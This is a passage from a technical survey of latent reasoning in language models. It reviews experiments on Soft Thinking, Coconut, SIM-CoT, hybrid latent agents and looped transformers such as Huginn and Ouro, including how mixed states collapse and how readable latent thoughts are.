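The benefit has been small. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) notes that both methods typically help only when a model is already good at the task. The original experiments used models with at least 27 billion parameters on tests where ordinary written reasoning scored over 80%. *Beyond Tokens* (Lv, Wang and colleagues) tested Soft Thinking with smaller models on four sets of general knowledge questions. Soft Thinking raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 50.7% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 48.2% to 49.1%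 in Qwen2.5 7B.

Lv and colleagues attribute the problem to content lost when an average of token embeddings replaces the hidden state, because hidden states usually lie outside the region that such averages can reach. Their method, DyLaR, subtracts the average from the hidden state, converts the remainder into a second average in the same way, and adds a weighted copy of this second average to the input. It does this only when the model's prediction is uncertain. Accuracy rose to 54.1% in Llama and 53.2% in Qwen.

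It's unclear whether recovered content explains these gains. Monet's base model is the vision version of Qwen2.5 7B. If hidden states in Qwen2.5 7B are anywhere near as long as Monet's, subtracting an average of length 1 or less from a state of length 240 would hardly change it. The second average would then be almost the same as the first, and adding it would mainly make the input vector longer. The rule for when to use latent input might explain more of the improvement.

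### Why the averages collapse to a single token

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether models process the averaged token embeddings that Soft Thinking uses as input differently from ordinary tokens. Every 50 steps while QwQ-32B solved math problems with Soft Thinking, they ran the model once on the average and once on the embedding of its most likely token. The resulting hidden states had a mean cosine similarity of 0.996 across layers.

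A major reason is that the averages contained little besides the top token. Their weights had a mean entropy of 0.18, about the same as a 96% to 4% split between two tokens. When the model was less certain, the candidates were usually prepositions or punctuation marks rather than different ways to solve the problem. The experiment therefore shows that Soft Thinking changes little in practice, but it doesn't show what a model would do with a more even mixture.

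Backour (2026) constructed such mixtures directly in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*. One input combined half of the embedding of a red thing, such as blood, with a quarter each of the embeddings of a green thing and a blue thing, such as grass and the sky. A model that preserved the mixture would give "red" a probability of 50% when asked for the color. The actual probability averaged 99.5% over six sets of words and ten wordings of the question.

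To find out where mixtures collapse, Backour blended two tokens with weights w and 1 − w and measured how far along the line between the two pure states the resulting hidden state lay:

α(w) = ⟨h(w) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

If a layer preserves the mixture, α(w) equals w. Backour summarized the deviations from this in a score that is 1 for perfect preservation and 0 if the state switches abruptly from one token to the other at w = 0.5. The table gives the score at the last layer and the average score for five models of the same architecture with random weights.

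| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The architecture alone distorts mixtures somewhat, but training makes the distortion much worse, especially in larger models. In Qwen3.5 4B, most of the drop in score occurs early, and the score is down to 0.51 by a quarter of the depth. This resembles the blended country names in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the state snapped to one country at about 38% depth. A mixture has a familiar size and directions, but during ordinary training every input stands for exactly one token, and the layers learn to identify that token. A content mismatch can therefore remain after the size and direction mismatches are gone.

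Even a model that preserved mixtures perfectly within each pass would lose them over several steps. Backour shows this with a simplified case in which only two tokens, A and B, compete. Let u be the weight of A minus the weight of B, so that 1 means pure A and 0 an even mixture. If neither token has an overall advantage, one step changes u to

u(t+1) = tanh(L · u(t) / 2)

The number L measures how differently the model would continue after A and after B. If L is greater than 2, small differences between the proportions of A and B grow. With L = 4, a 60–40 mixture becomes about 97–3 after four steps. If L is less than 2, the differences shrink. With L = 1, the same mixture is almost exactly 50–50 after four steps, as is every other mixture, so the original proportions are lost here too. When Backour measured L in Qwen3.5 4B and a small Gemma 4 model, it was mostly above 2, where the more likely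 token takes over.

Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more even and lowers the effective L, but it only replaces one kind of loss with the other. Because the distortion depends on the context, a fixed transformation of the weights can't generally undo it. Backour proves that an exact correction needs information about the current context, and that the amount needed can grow with the number of tokens in the mixture.

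## Training a model to take its own hidden states as input

Unmodified models gain little from receiving their last hidden state or an average of token embeddings as input. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model to work with such states. Much of the later work on latent reasoning builds on their method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought").

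### How Coconut replaces written steps with vectors

A Coconut model has two modes. In language mode it writes tokens as usual. A special marker after the question switches it to latent mode, where it skips the choice of a token and takes its last hidden state as the next input:

input(t) = h(t − 1) in latent mode, e(xₜ) in language mode

Here h(t − 1) is the last hidden state at the previous position, after the final normalization, and e(xₜ) is the embedding of token xₜ. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, another marker switches the model back, and it writes the rest of its answer.

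Hao and colleagues note that the final normalization keeps the fed-back states from becoming too large. But in Monet, normalized states had about 290 times the magnitude of text embeddings, so training may also have to deal with this difference in scale.

The model learns to use continuous thoughts through a curriculum. Suppose a math problem has the written solution 12 × 3 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30, 30 ÷ 5 = 6. Training then goes through four stages:

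1. The model learns to write all three steps and the answer.
2. Two continuous thoughts replace "12 × 3 = 36", and the model writes the other two steps and the answer.
3. Four continuous thoughts replace the first two steps.
4. Six continuous thoughts replace all three steps, and the model writes only the answer.

If a problem has more than three steps, a last stage removes the remaining text without adding thoughts.

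Only the remaining text counts toward the training error, so a continuous thought only has to help the model predict that text and doesn't have to encode the step it replaces. Because the model doesn't choose a token at each thought, the training signal can flow back through the thought into the layers that produced it. But each thought has to be finished before the next can start, so a solution with six thoughts requires seven passes through the model in a row.

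### What the thoughts add to the curriculum

Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8K math problems and two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle states which made-up categories belong to which others, and the model has to find a chain of these statements that leads to one of two possible answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
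|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Curriculum with pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Curriculum with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Without the curriculum, Coconut did no better than a model trained only on answers. Training on questions and answers alone evidently wasn't enough for the model to learn useful continuous thoughts.

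Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 points on ProsQA, but variants without continuous thoughts did nearly as well, including one that used pause tokens instead. A pause token has the same embedding for every question, so it gives the model extra positions to compute at without carrying any late-layer result back to the first layer. The curriculum must therefore account for nearly all of the lead. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts beat pause tokens by ten points. This is better evidence that the model uses the fed-back states, which probably let it continue a calculation for another full pass through its layers.

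GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained Coconut on Qwen3-8B in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*. The retrained model solved 46.6% of MATH-500, compared with 11.3% for a model trained only on answers and 24.8% for one trained with a similar curriculum but no thoughts. Written reasoning reached 80.6% but took about 2,100 tokens per problem, while Coconut wrote about ten.

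### Several search paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues interrupted latent mode and made the model write its next step, to see what a continuous thought contains. In one puzzle, the most likely category was "lempus" after one thought, at 33%, and "rorpus" after two, at 87%. "Rorpus" follows from another option, "grimpus", rather than from "lempus". They interpret this as a breadth-first search, which follows all options one step at a time instead of committing to one. The probabilities alone can't show that, because an uncertain model spreads its prediction over several tokens even when it isn't searching.

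Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can search in this way. Its input is a list of one-way links between points, a starting point and two candidate destinations, of which exactly one is reachable. The researchers chose weights that make the thought after c steps equal to

t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) · Σ u(v), summed over all v in V(c)

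V(c) is the set of points reachable within c steps, |V(c)| is its size, and u(v) is the input embedding of point v. Suppose the links are A→B, A→C and C→D, and the search starts at A. The first thought is (u(A) + u(B) + u(C))/√3, and the second is (u(A) + u(B) + u(C) + u(D))/2.

The first layer gathers the start and end of each link at one position. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link whose start it already contains and adds that link's end. A feed-forward sublayer then deletes weak entries, which are noise from attention, and gives all remaining points equal weight. After enough steps, the model checks which of the two candidates the thought contains.

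The model needs at most as many thoughts as the graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected points. With the best known method for written reasoning in a transformer of fixed depth, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of points. But nobody has proved that written reasoning requires that many steps, and Zhu, Hao and colleagues leave the question open.

The proof also avoids the mismatch by assuming that each thought is a sum of input embeddings, which the first layer can process. In GPT-2, the last hidden state starts out as a prediction instead. The proof further assumes that all embeddings are at right angles to one another, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens, but GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens.

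Training can produce something similar in a very small model. Zhu, Hao and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on ProsQA puzzles, representing each category as a single token. It solved nearly all the puzzles with continuous thoughts, while models that wrote out their reasoning solved about 75% with two layers and 83% with twelve. Each thought was most similar to the input embeddings of reachable categories, especially those the search had just reached. The pattern also appeared when the training targets were random categories at the right distance instead of the next one on the correct path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) studies how training produces such mixtures on the same graph problem.

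A pretrained model would probably have to unlearn part of its training before it could search this way, since mixtures of tokens tended to collapse into a single token in Backour's experiments.

### A formal comparison with written reasoning

In theory, latent reasoning has the advantage of working on several intermediate results at once. Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, compare written reasoning with looped transformers. To calculate (3 + 5) × (2 + 4), a model that reasons in writing produces 8, then 6, then 48, while a looped model can compute both sums in one pass and multiply them in the next. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments, where looped models needed fewer iterations to evaluate arithmetic expressions and to determine whether points in a graph are connected.

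Written reasoning has an advantage over looping when a task requires random choices, because the model can draw each token at random. When models had to sample valid colorings of a graph, those that reasoned in writing came closer to choosing all colorings equally often than the looped model, whose samples were concentrated on fewer colorings.

These results apply only partly to Coconut. A looped model updates every position on each pass, whereas Coconut adds one vector at a time. The theory, like the proof about graph search, shows only that suitable weights exist.

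### Collapse as latent steps increase

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that adding continuous thoughts, which should allow more computation, improved accuracy only up to a point. When they trained Coconut on math problems, accuracy generally rose as they increased the number of latent steps from one to four, but collapsed to 12.5% with five.

In the failed model, the thoughts had become nearly identical to one another and had moved away from the center of the token embeddings. Decoding them with the unembedding matrix produced mostly numbers and hardly any operators such as plus or minus, which the model also needs to solve the problem.

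The drift from the token embeddings looks like a growing mismatch, but the distance from the center increases both when a vector turns in a new direction and when it only gets longer, so this measurement can't distinguish the two. The timing also doesn't show whether the drift caused the collapse or resulted from it.

Wei and colleagues blame the lack of guidance for individual thoughts. In SIM-CoT, a second language model receives only the k-th thought, z(k), during training and has to write the k-th step of the solution. The training error is

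L = −λ₁ Σ log p(step k | z(k)) − λ₂ log p(answer | question, z(1), …, z(K))

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two goals. Training backpropagates the second model's errors into the thoughts, so each thought has to contain its step. After training, the researchers discard the second model, so answering takes no longer than before.

SIM-CoT was also applied to CODI, which trains a model so that its hidden state just before the answer matches the one it has after writing out its reasoning. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K.

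| Model and method | Answers only | Latent steps | Latent steps with SIM-CoT | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 19.1 | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 28.8 | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 28.8 | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 38.3 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 39.5 | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

SIM-CoT improved every model tested and kept training stable with up to eight latent steps. With GPT-2, it also beat written reasoning, though the written solutions were only short equations, about 28 tokens per problem.

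Larger models benefited less. Plain Coconut raised the answer-only score by 17.5 points in GPT-2 but by 4.4 in Llama 3.2 1B. With SIM-CoT, latent steps scored about two points lower than written steps in the best 1B model and more than seven points lower in the 8B model. A stronger pretrained model can make better use of written steps, and it may also be harder to train on a new kind of input.

### Errors that no token corrects

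When a model writes a wrong token, the next input is still a familiar embedding. A slightly wrong vector has no such safeguard. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, describe the resulting problem in a system that alternates between latent steps and text. A small network, the adapter, converts each last hidden state h into the next input v:

v = h + W₂σ(W₁h)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ are trainable, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The adapter learns to make v match the embedding of the token at the same position in a written version of the solution.

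During the adapter's training, the language model receives the correct embeddings. In use, it receives the adapter's output, which is always slightly off. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. When the model generates text, rounding to a token removes small deviations. Latent mode has no such rounding, so a deviation changes the next hidden state, which changes the next input, and this can repeat for tens or hundreds of steps.

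Whether the errors compound depends on whether each pass enlarges or shrinks them. An error of 1% of the vector's length would grow as large as the vector itself after about 95 passes if each pass enlarged it by 5%, but would shrink toward zero if each pass reduced it by 5%.

Zou, Qi and colleagues added a two-pass training stage to prepare the model to take its own vectors as input. The first pass uses the correct embeddings and records the adapter's outputs, and the second uses those outputs in place of the embeddings. The added stage raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.8% to 84.2%, slightly above the 83.8% of a model trained only on text.

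The improvement fits their explanation, though some of it could come from more training. The recorded vectors come from a pass with correct inputs, so each contains the error of only one step. The model was never trained on errors that had built up over many steps, yet it performed well in use. Compounding may therefore be a smaller problem than the argument implies, at least after a model has learned to tolerate slightly wrong vectors.

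### One space for prediction and thought

Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, suggest that Coconut struggles partly because the last hidden state has to both predict the next token and carry the model's reasoning, a conflict they call a "tug-of-war". In this report's terms, this is a content mismatch that training can't fully resolve, because the model still needs its last layer for predictions.

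If so, a separate module for thinking should help. They tested a design by Liu and colleagues in which a second network, the coprocessor, reads the main model's stored keys and values and returns several vectors. The main model then takes these vectors as input embeddings. For comparison, they gave a single model the same number of extra input vectors. The model learned these vectors during training, and they were the same for every question. The table shows accuracy in percent.

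| System | GPT-2, GSM8K | GPT-2, ProsQA | Qwen3 0.6B, GSM8K | Qwen3 0.6B, ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coprocessor with frozen main model | 16.5 | 52.6 | 22.4 | 81.0 |
| Coprocessor and main model trained together | 31.5 | 99.0 | 38.6 | 99.5 |
| Single model with extra vectors | 26.5 | 97.7 | 38.5 | 99.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 | not tested | not tested |

The results give the tug-of-war argument little support. In Qwen3, adding the second network barely improved on a single model with fixed vectors. In GPT-2, Coconut did best on GSM8K even though it uses one network for everything. The comparison isn't decisive, because the coprocessor produces all its vectors in one pass rather than in a chain of steps, as Coconut does.

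The gap between the first two rows is more relevant to reuse. In both systems, a trained network produces vectors for the main model's first layer, but accuracy was far higher when the main model could adapt to them than when it was frozen. Some of that gain must come from the main model learning the task itself.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether it matters that latent vectors resemble one another, as they did in the collapsed Coconut model. For each pair of vectors, they measured how much of one vector's variation lay within the main directions of the other. The average was 99% after training on ordinary text and 91% after training on GSM8K. They then added a penalty that pushed the vectors toward right angles:

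L_orth = average of cos²(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

The penalty raised accuracy with 16 vectors from 51.1% to 62.6% in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It brought no consistent gain on GSM8K and worsened predictions of ordinary text. Similar vectors therefore waste capacity in some tasks, but similarity alone probably doesn't explain why latent reasoning fails.

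### Does the model use what it receives?

A model could also learn to ignore its continuous thoughts and solve the problem without them. Yang and colleagues tested this in Switch, a system they built on Qwen3-8B. Switch writes most of its reasoning as text but can enter latent mode at any point, where it takes its last hidden state, unaltered, as its next input. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers. Switch reached 79.3% on MATH-500, close to the 80.6% for written reasoning, but it also wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem.

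The researchers then interfered with the fed-back states in problems the model had solved with the help of latent steps, so accuracy without interference was 100% by definition.

| What the model received at latent positions | Accuracy on the subset |
|---|---|
| Its own hidden state | 100% |
| A random vector of the same length | 90.5% |
| Nothing, because the latent steps were skipped | 81.0% |
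| A vector of zeros | 33.3% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state. The results with random vectors are evidence against this, because the model still solved nine out of ten problems even though those vectors contain no information about the problem. Zeros more likely do damage because the model can't process them at all, since a zero vector has no direction for normalization to preserve.

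The figures would also fit a subset of only 21 problems. In that case, the random vector made two answers wrong and skipping the latent steps made four wrong, a difference too small to show which did more harm. The score on this subset started at 100%, so any disturbance could only lower it. On a broader set of MATH-500 problems, the same training run scored 72.6% undisturbed, 72% with random vectors and 70% without latent steps. Accuracy apparently depended little on the content of the few latent steps because the model wrote out so much reasoning around them.

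Zou, Qi and colleagues got a very different result with their hybrid agents when they replaced the latent vectors in several ways and measured accuracy on MATH-500.

| Change to the latent vectors | 8B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Nearest token embedding, at the original length | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Shuffled order within a stretch | 73.2% | 76.4% |
| Added noise twice as long as the vector | 66.4% | 70.2% |
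| The same average vector everywhere | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Vectors from another problem | 44.8% | 48.6% |
| Random token embeddings | 41.2% | 44.6% |

Vectors from another problem have normal lengths and directions, so the loss of about 40 points must come from their content. The noise did less harm although it changed the vectors more. That makes sense because the noisy vectors still have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 to the originals, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is far higher than that of unrelated vectors.

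The comparison also shows a gap in the Switch experiment, because none of Yang and colleagues' four test conditions uses a state from another problem. The model may disregard a random vector because it means nothing to the model, but a state from another problem would mislead the model if it uses such states at all.

### Decoding continuous thoughts

Researchers have several ways to read a continuous thought, and can check the results of some better than others. Hao and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the first thought in a math problem and found intermediate results of the calculation. This method is the logit lens applied to the final layer, where it works best, but it shows only which token the model would be likely to output next from that state.

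In Switch, the same method was less informative. At every latent step, the most likely token was the marker that ends latent mode. At the first step, some lower-ranked tokens were related to the problem, such as "arc" and "angle" for a trigonometry question. The model stayed in latent mode only because the researchers required at least four steps. They conclude that any useful computation happens in the first step.

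SIM-CoT's second language model can write out a whole equation for each thought, which makes errors easier to find. But the method trains the thoughts to contain these equations, so the results don't show what thoughts would contain without such training. The second model might also fill in part of a step itself. For example, if a thought contained only 12, 3 and a multiplication sign, the model could work out 36.

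Researchers can read the hybrid agents' latent vectors by looking up the nearest token embedding for each one. Feeding these embeddings back in place of the vectors lowered the models' scores by only one or two points, so the readable text captures almost everything in the vectors that mattered for the answer. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to inspect the reasoning, but it also means that each vector carried little more information than one token. The hybrid agents needed up to 54% fewer steps than comparable text-based agents. Since a latent step still takes a full pass through the layers, most of this saving probably comes from shorter solutions.

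### What training changes

The hybrid agents also show how far training alone can adapt a model to raw hidden states. Zou, Qi and colleagues trained several versions of the 14B model that differed only in how they converted the last hidden state into the next input.

| Conversion | MATH-500 | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, raw hidden state | 71.4% | 73.7% | 24.5% |
| One-layer projection | 83.6% | 79.7% | 28.5% |
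| Two-layer projection | 85.8% | 81.0% | 31.5% |
| Hidden state plus two-layer correction | 88.2% | 81.7% | 34.5% |

Training could change the weights of all four versions, but it didn't remove the mismatch in the one without an adapter. A one-layer projection recovered most of the lost performance on MATH-500. Such a projection can do little beyond rescaling a vector and changing its coordinates, which suggests that much of the remaining mismatch was in scale and coordinates. The training target may exaggerate the benefit of an adapter, because it requires the input to resemble a token embedding. Without an adapter, the last hidden state has to meet that requirement while also being used to predict the next token.

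For pretrained models, training mostly works around the mismatch. The hybrid agents turn the late state back into something close to a token, and Switch does most of its reasoning in text. Coconut feeds the raw state to the early layers, and its gains over pause tokens and over a curriculum without thoughts indicate that these layers learn to use some of it. Training most clearly removed the mismatch in Zhu, Hao and colleagues' two-layer model, which was trained from scratch and learned its embeddings and its thoughts together.

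## Models built to send late states back through the same layers

Coconut and its successors train a pretrained model to accept its own hidden states as input. Looped transformers learn to do this over a much longer training run, often from the start. They feed a block's output back into the same block, at the same position in the text.

### Huginn: a loop in the middle of the model

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two layers, the prelude P, encode the text. Four layers, the core R, then run r times, and the last two, the coda C, turn the result into a prediction:

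e = P(x)

s(0) = random noise

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1, …, r

p = C(s(r))

Here x is the text, e is its encoded form, and s(i) holds one vector per position after pass i. During training on 800 billion tokens, the number of passes varied at random around an average of 32. With 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 · 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The core never receives raw token embeddings, and its output never goes straight to the unembedding. Geiping and colleagues based this split on studies of ordinary models, including Sun and colleagues' experiments with rearranged layers. The loop therefore stays within the region where repeating layers does the least harm in ordinary models.

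A normalization at the end of the core stops the state from growing with each pass. At the start of the next pass, a learned matrix combines the state with e. This matrix can also rescale the state or change its coordinates before the first core layer processes it.

Supplying e again at every pass is called input injection. Geiping and colleagues wanted the final state not to depend on the random noise at the start, but if the text were also supplied only at the start, its influence would fade along with the noise. Suppose the state is a single number s and each pass computes 0.5s + e. With e = 2, starting at 0 gives 2, 3 and 3.5, and starting at 10 gives 7, 5.5 and 4.75. Both sequences approach 4. With e = 3, the state approaches 6 instead. Without e, each pass computes 0.5s, and the state shrinks toward 0 for every text.

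### Ouro: a loop through the whole stack

Ouro, which Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues released in 2025, has no separate input and output layers. Both versions run all their layers four times; the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 layers and the 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24. Between loops, the top layer's output goes back into the first layer. The same step ruined Qwen3-1.7B's performance in the training-free experiments.

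Ouro can do this because its training counts the errors of the next-token predictions made at the end of every loop. The unembedding must therefore be able to read the state at each of these points, and this is where the states are most readable. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* reports that the most likely token after the third loop matches the model's final prediction in 92% of cases. One layer before the end of the fourth loop, the figure is only 71%, even though that state has gone through 47 more layers.

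*Learning from Recurrence* (Chen, Elsdon and Goksen, 2026) used GSM8K math problems to test both models and three ordinary models that other researchers had converted into looped ones.

| Model | Origin | Passes | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after all passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | Trained as a loop | 32 | 0.0% | 32.4% |
| Ouro | Trained as a loop | 4 | 26.2% | 79.7% |
| Retro-LLaMA | Converted | 8 | 25.6% | 46.2% |
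| Retro-OLMo | Converted | 16 | 29.5% | 45.9% |
| LoopUS | Converted | 8 | 0.1% | 48.8% |

All five models depend on their later passes, so their layers can use returning states. The table doesn't show which design is better, because the models also differ in size and training data. The low scores after one pass also exaggerate the benefit of looping, because a model that has learned to produce its answer over 32 passes can't be expected to give a good one after a single pass.

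### Following a concept across Ouro's loop boundary

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* examines what happens to a concept when Ouro starts a new loop. The researchers applied the J-lens, which uses average derivatives, to the looped model by treating each run of a layer as a separate layer. Counted this way, Ouro-2.6B has 192 layers.

A lens from each of these layers to the model's final state produced only punctuation in the first three loops. The researchers then fitted separate lenses to the end of each loop, and these did show content. Their main example was the riddle "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". In the middle of the first loop, the lenses' word lists contained literal words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second, third and fourth loops, they contained "Italy", which isn't in the prompt.

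To find out why the long lens had missed this, the researchers took a state from the middle of the second loop and multiplied it by the average Jacobian from there to the middle of the third. The real states at both points contained "Italy", so a map that preserved the concept should have produced a vector that pointed toward it. But the mapped vector's component along "Italy" was only about 0.1 times the real third-loop state's, a ratio no higher than for control words, while the vector as a whole kept 0.27 to 0.46 of its size.

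A J-lens weakens with distance in any model because the effects in different texts increasingly cancel out when averaged. The researchers therefore compared this path with others over which the lens still worked.

| Path of the mapped state | Layers apart | Similarity to the real state | Does "Italy" survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layer to a later one | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
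| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

In Qwen, an ordinary model, the concept survived even though the mapped state resembled the real one less than it did in Ouro. Distance and general distortion therefore don't easily explain why the concept was lost in Ouro. The researchers conclude that each Ouro loop decodes its results into a state close to a token prediction, and the next loop encodes them again in the form its middle layers use. On this account, the model learned to translate between the two forms during training.

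However, the figure of 0.1 comes from a single riddle. The real state in the third loop also contains the concept, so the model itself doesn't lose it. The failure is in one particular linear map, an average Jacobian, which isn't necessarily the best one. A matrix fitted by regression to many pairs of states might carry "Italy" across the boundary. If it did, much of the mismatch would be a difference in coordinates. The researchers didn't report such a test.

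### Do later loops rebuild what is missing?

The same researchers also swapped one concept for another in Ouro's states, as in the earlier experiments on Claude. When they did this in the second, third and fourth loops, the answer changed as intended in 38% of 192 trials, close to the 42% for Qwen. Swapping in the second loop alone had a success rate of 21%. In the failed trials, the new answer typically ranked 7th at the end of the second loop but had dropped to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place. The later loops apparently recomputed the original concept from the rest of the state.

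Swapping only in the fourth loop succeeded in 25% of trials. The fourth loop is the last, so no later loop could have undone the swap in the failed trials. In those trials, the original answer already ranked first when the loop began, and the swap raised the new answer only to about 11th.

Ouro's ability to rebuild deleted information has limits. Deleting a single concept's direction in the second loop left all 42 originally correct answers intact, but when the ten directions that best reproduced each state were deleted, only 6 of the 42 stayed correct. Deleting ten directions for random words, in all the later loops, left 37 correct. Ouro doesn't receive the text again in later loops, so a broad deletion may remove information about the question as well as intermediate results.

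Another experiment suggests that the states sent back through the layers carry more than a token prediction. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, gave models short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and asked for the value of D. Each program contained several such chains, so the model had to track which line belonged to which chain. The researchers froze Ouro-1.4B and trained only a 32,769-parameter adjustment to the state entering one early layer. Probes of the states then correctly identified each line's chain for the first 4 lines of a program after one loop, 9 after two, 25 after three and all 40 after four.

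Each loop thus continued from where the previous one had stopped. The states passed between loops must have recorded which of many lines belonged to the chain, even though the token after a finished line is usually just a line break, which contains no information about the chain. In a separate test, the researchers applied an adjustment only in the first loop. The model could then follow 9.5 lines after two loops and 21.5 after three, so the original layers could continue the work without the adjustment. Ouro's loop-end states may be close to tokens in form, but they must also contain other information that the early layers have learned to use.

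### Huginn recomputes its results from the text

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* uses Huginn as a comparison because Huginn does not have to make a prediction between passes. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable in the second or third pass and stayed readable through the last of the test's 16 passes. Each lens worked only for states within about two passes of its target, so covering the whole loop required a series of lenses.

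They interpret this as a contrast with Ouro, where the lens can't track the concept across the boundary. But the comparison is uneven, because two passes through Huginn's core cover only eight layers, while the path across Ouro's boundary covers at least 32. The Qwen comparison is better evidence that distance isn't the problem in Ouro.

"Tokyo" might remain readable because the state stores it, or because the core works it out again from the injected text at every pass. To test this, the researchers first cut off the injection from the eighth pass onward. The answer's typical rank fell from 11th to 2,749th within one pass and then to about 40,000th, no better than chance. But this doesn't prove that the state stored nothing, because the core never learned to work without e and might fail for that reason alone.

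A second test avoids the problem by giving the core an ordinary input. The researchers replaced e, from some pass onward, with the encoding of another prompt that differed by one word. In all 30 trials the model gave the correct continuation for the new prompt, even when the replacement began at the 12th of 16 passes. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one came close to the top within about four. Huginn therefore seems to keep recomputing the answer for simple facts instead of storing it, so the returning state doesn't necessarily preserve content that stays readable throughout a loop.

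On longer tasks, a model must rely more on the state fed back to it. After Jin and colleagues trained a similar small adjustment for Huginn, the model could follow 31 lines of a program after eight passes and 58 after sixteen. The text was the same at every pass, so the later progress must have depended on what earlier passes had left in the state.

Looping also makes some states easier to read. In the lens study, applying the unembedding directly to Huginn's states gave the token the model wrote as the top token in 15–25% of cases, at almost every depth of the loop. This share never exceeded 9% in the middle layers of Qwen. In Ouro, it was 1–7% within a loop and 64–71% at the loop ends. Huginn is trained only on its final predictions, but because the number of passes varies, its coda has to work with states from many depths. This probably pushes all of them toward a readable form, though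 the top token matches in at most a quarter of cases, so most of the content remains hidden.

### Converting an ordinary model

Huginn's design mostly avoids the mismatch between the top and bottom of the stack, while Ouro learns to translate between the two. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) started with neither remedy in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, where they fed the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B's full 24-layer stack back into the first layer twice, without adding any parameters. The mismatch is large in this model. A typical entry of the final hidden state has a size of about 8, more than 500 times the 0.015 typical of an input embedding.

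Before any further training, looping raised the model's error on held-out math solutions from 0.2493 to 3.00 bits per byte. The probability it typically assigned to each correct byte fell from about 84% to 12.5%. Within 100 training steps, or about 52 million tokens, the looped model's error was lower than the original model's.

The damage was so large that the 100 steps of training must have repaired nearly all of it, though some mismatch may have remained. Ordinary training would also have lowered the error, because the held-out problems came from the same collection as the training data. The fast recovery would fit a mismatch in scale or coordinates, which fairly small changes to the weights could correct, but the experiment didn't distinguish these from a mismatch in content. After the full training run of 2.3 billion tokens, the looped model solved 51.0% of GSM8K, compared with 49.3%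 for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Both scored 36.2% on MATH-500.

Huang and colleagues also converted the same model in a way that comes closer to reusing a late state as input. Each token's final hidden state goes to all layers at the next position, where learned matrices translate it and add it to the residual stream and to the vectors that attention uses. The state supplements the ordinary token embedding. The new matrices start at zero, so the converted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

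This version reached 53.7% on GSM8K and 39.6% on MATH-500. It beat the looped model on both tests while using one pass per token instead of three. However, its training steps took 2.3 times as long as ordinary ones, so it may have benefited from the extra computation. Each result also comes from a single run.

The scale of the state probably mattered here too. Huang and colleagues first fed the state back without rescaling it, and training failed within two steps. They then rescaled the state so that its typical entry had size 1 and cut the learning rate for the new parameters to a tenth. Training worked after that, but they made both changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

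### Is input injection necessary?

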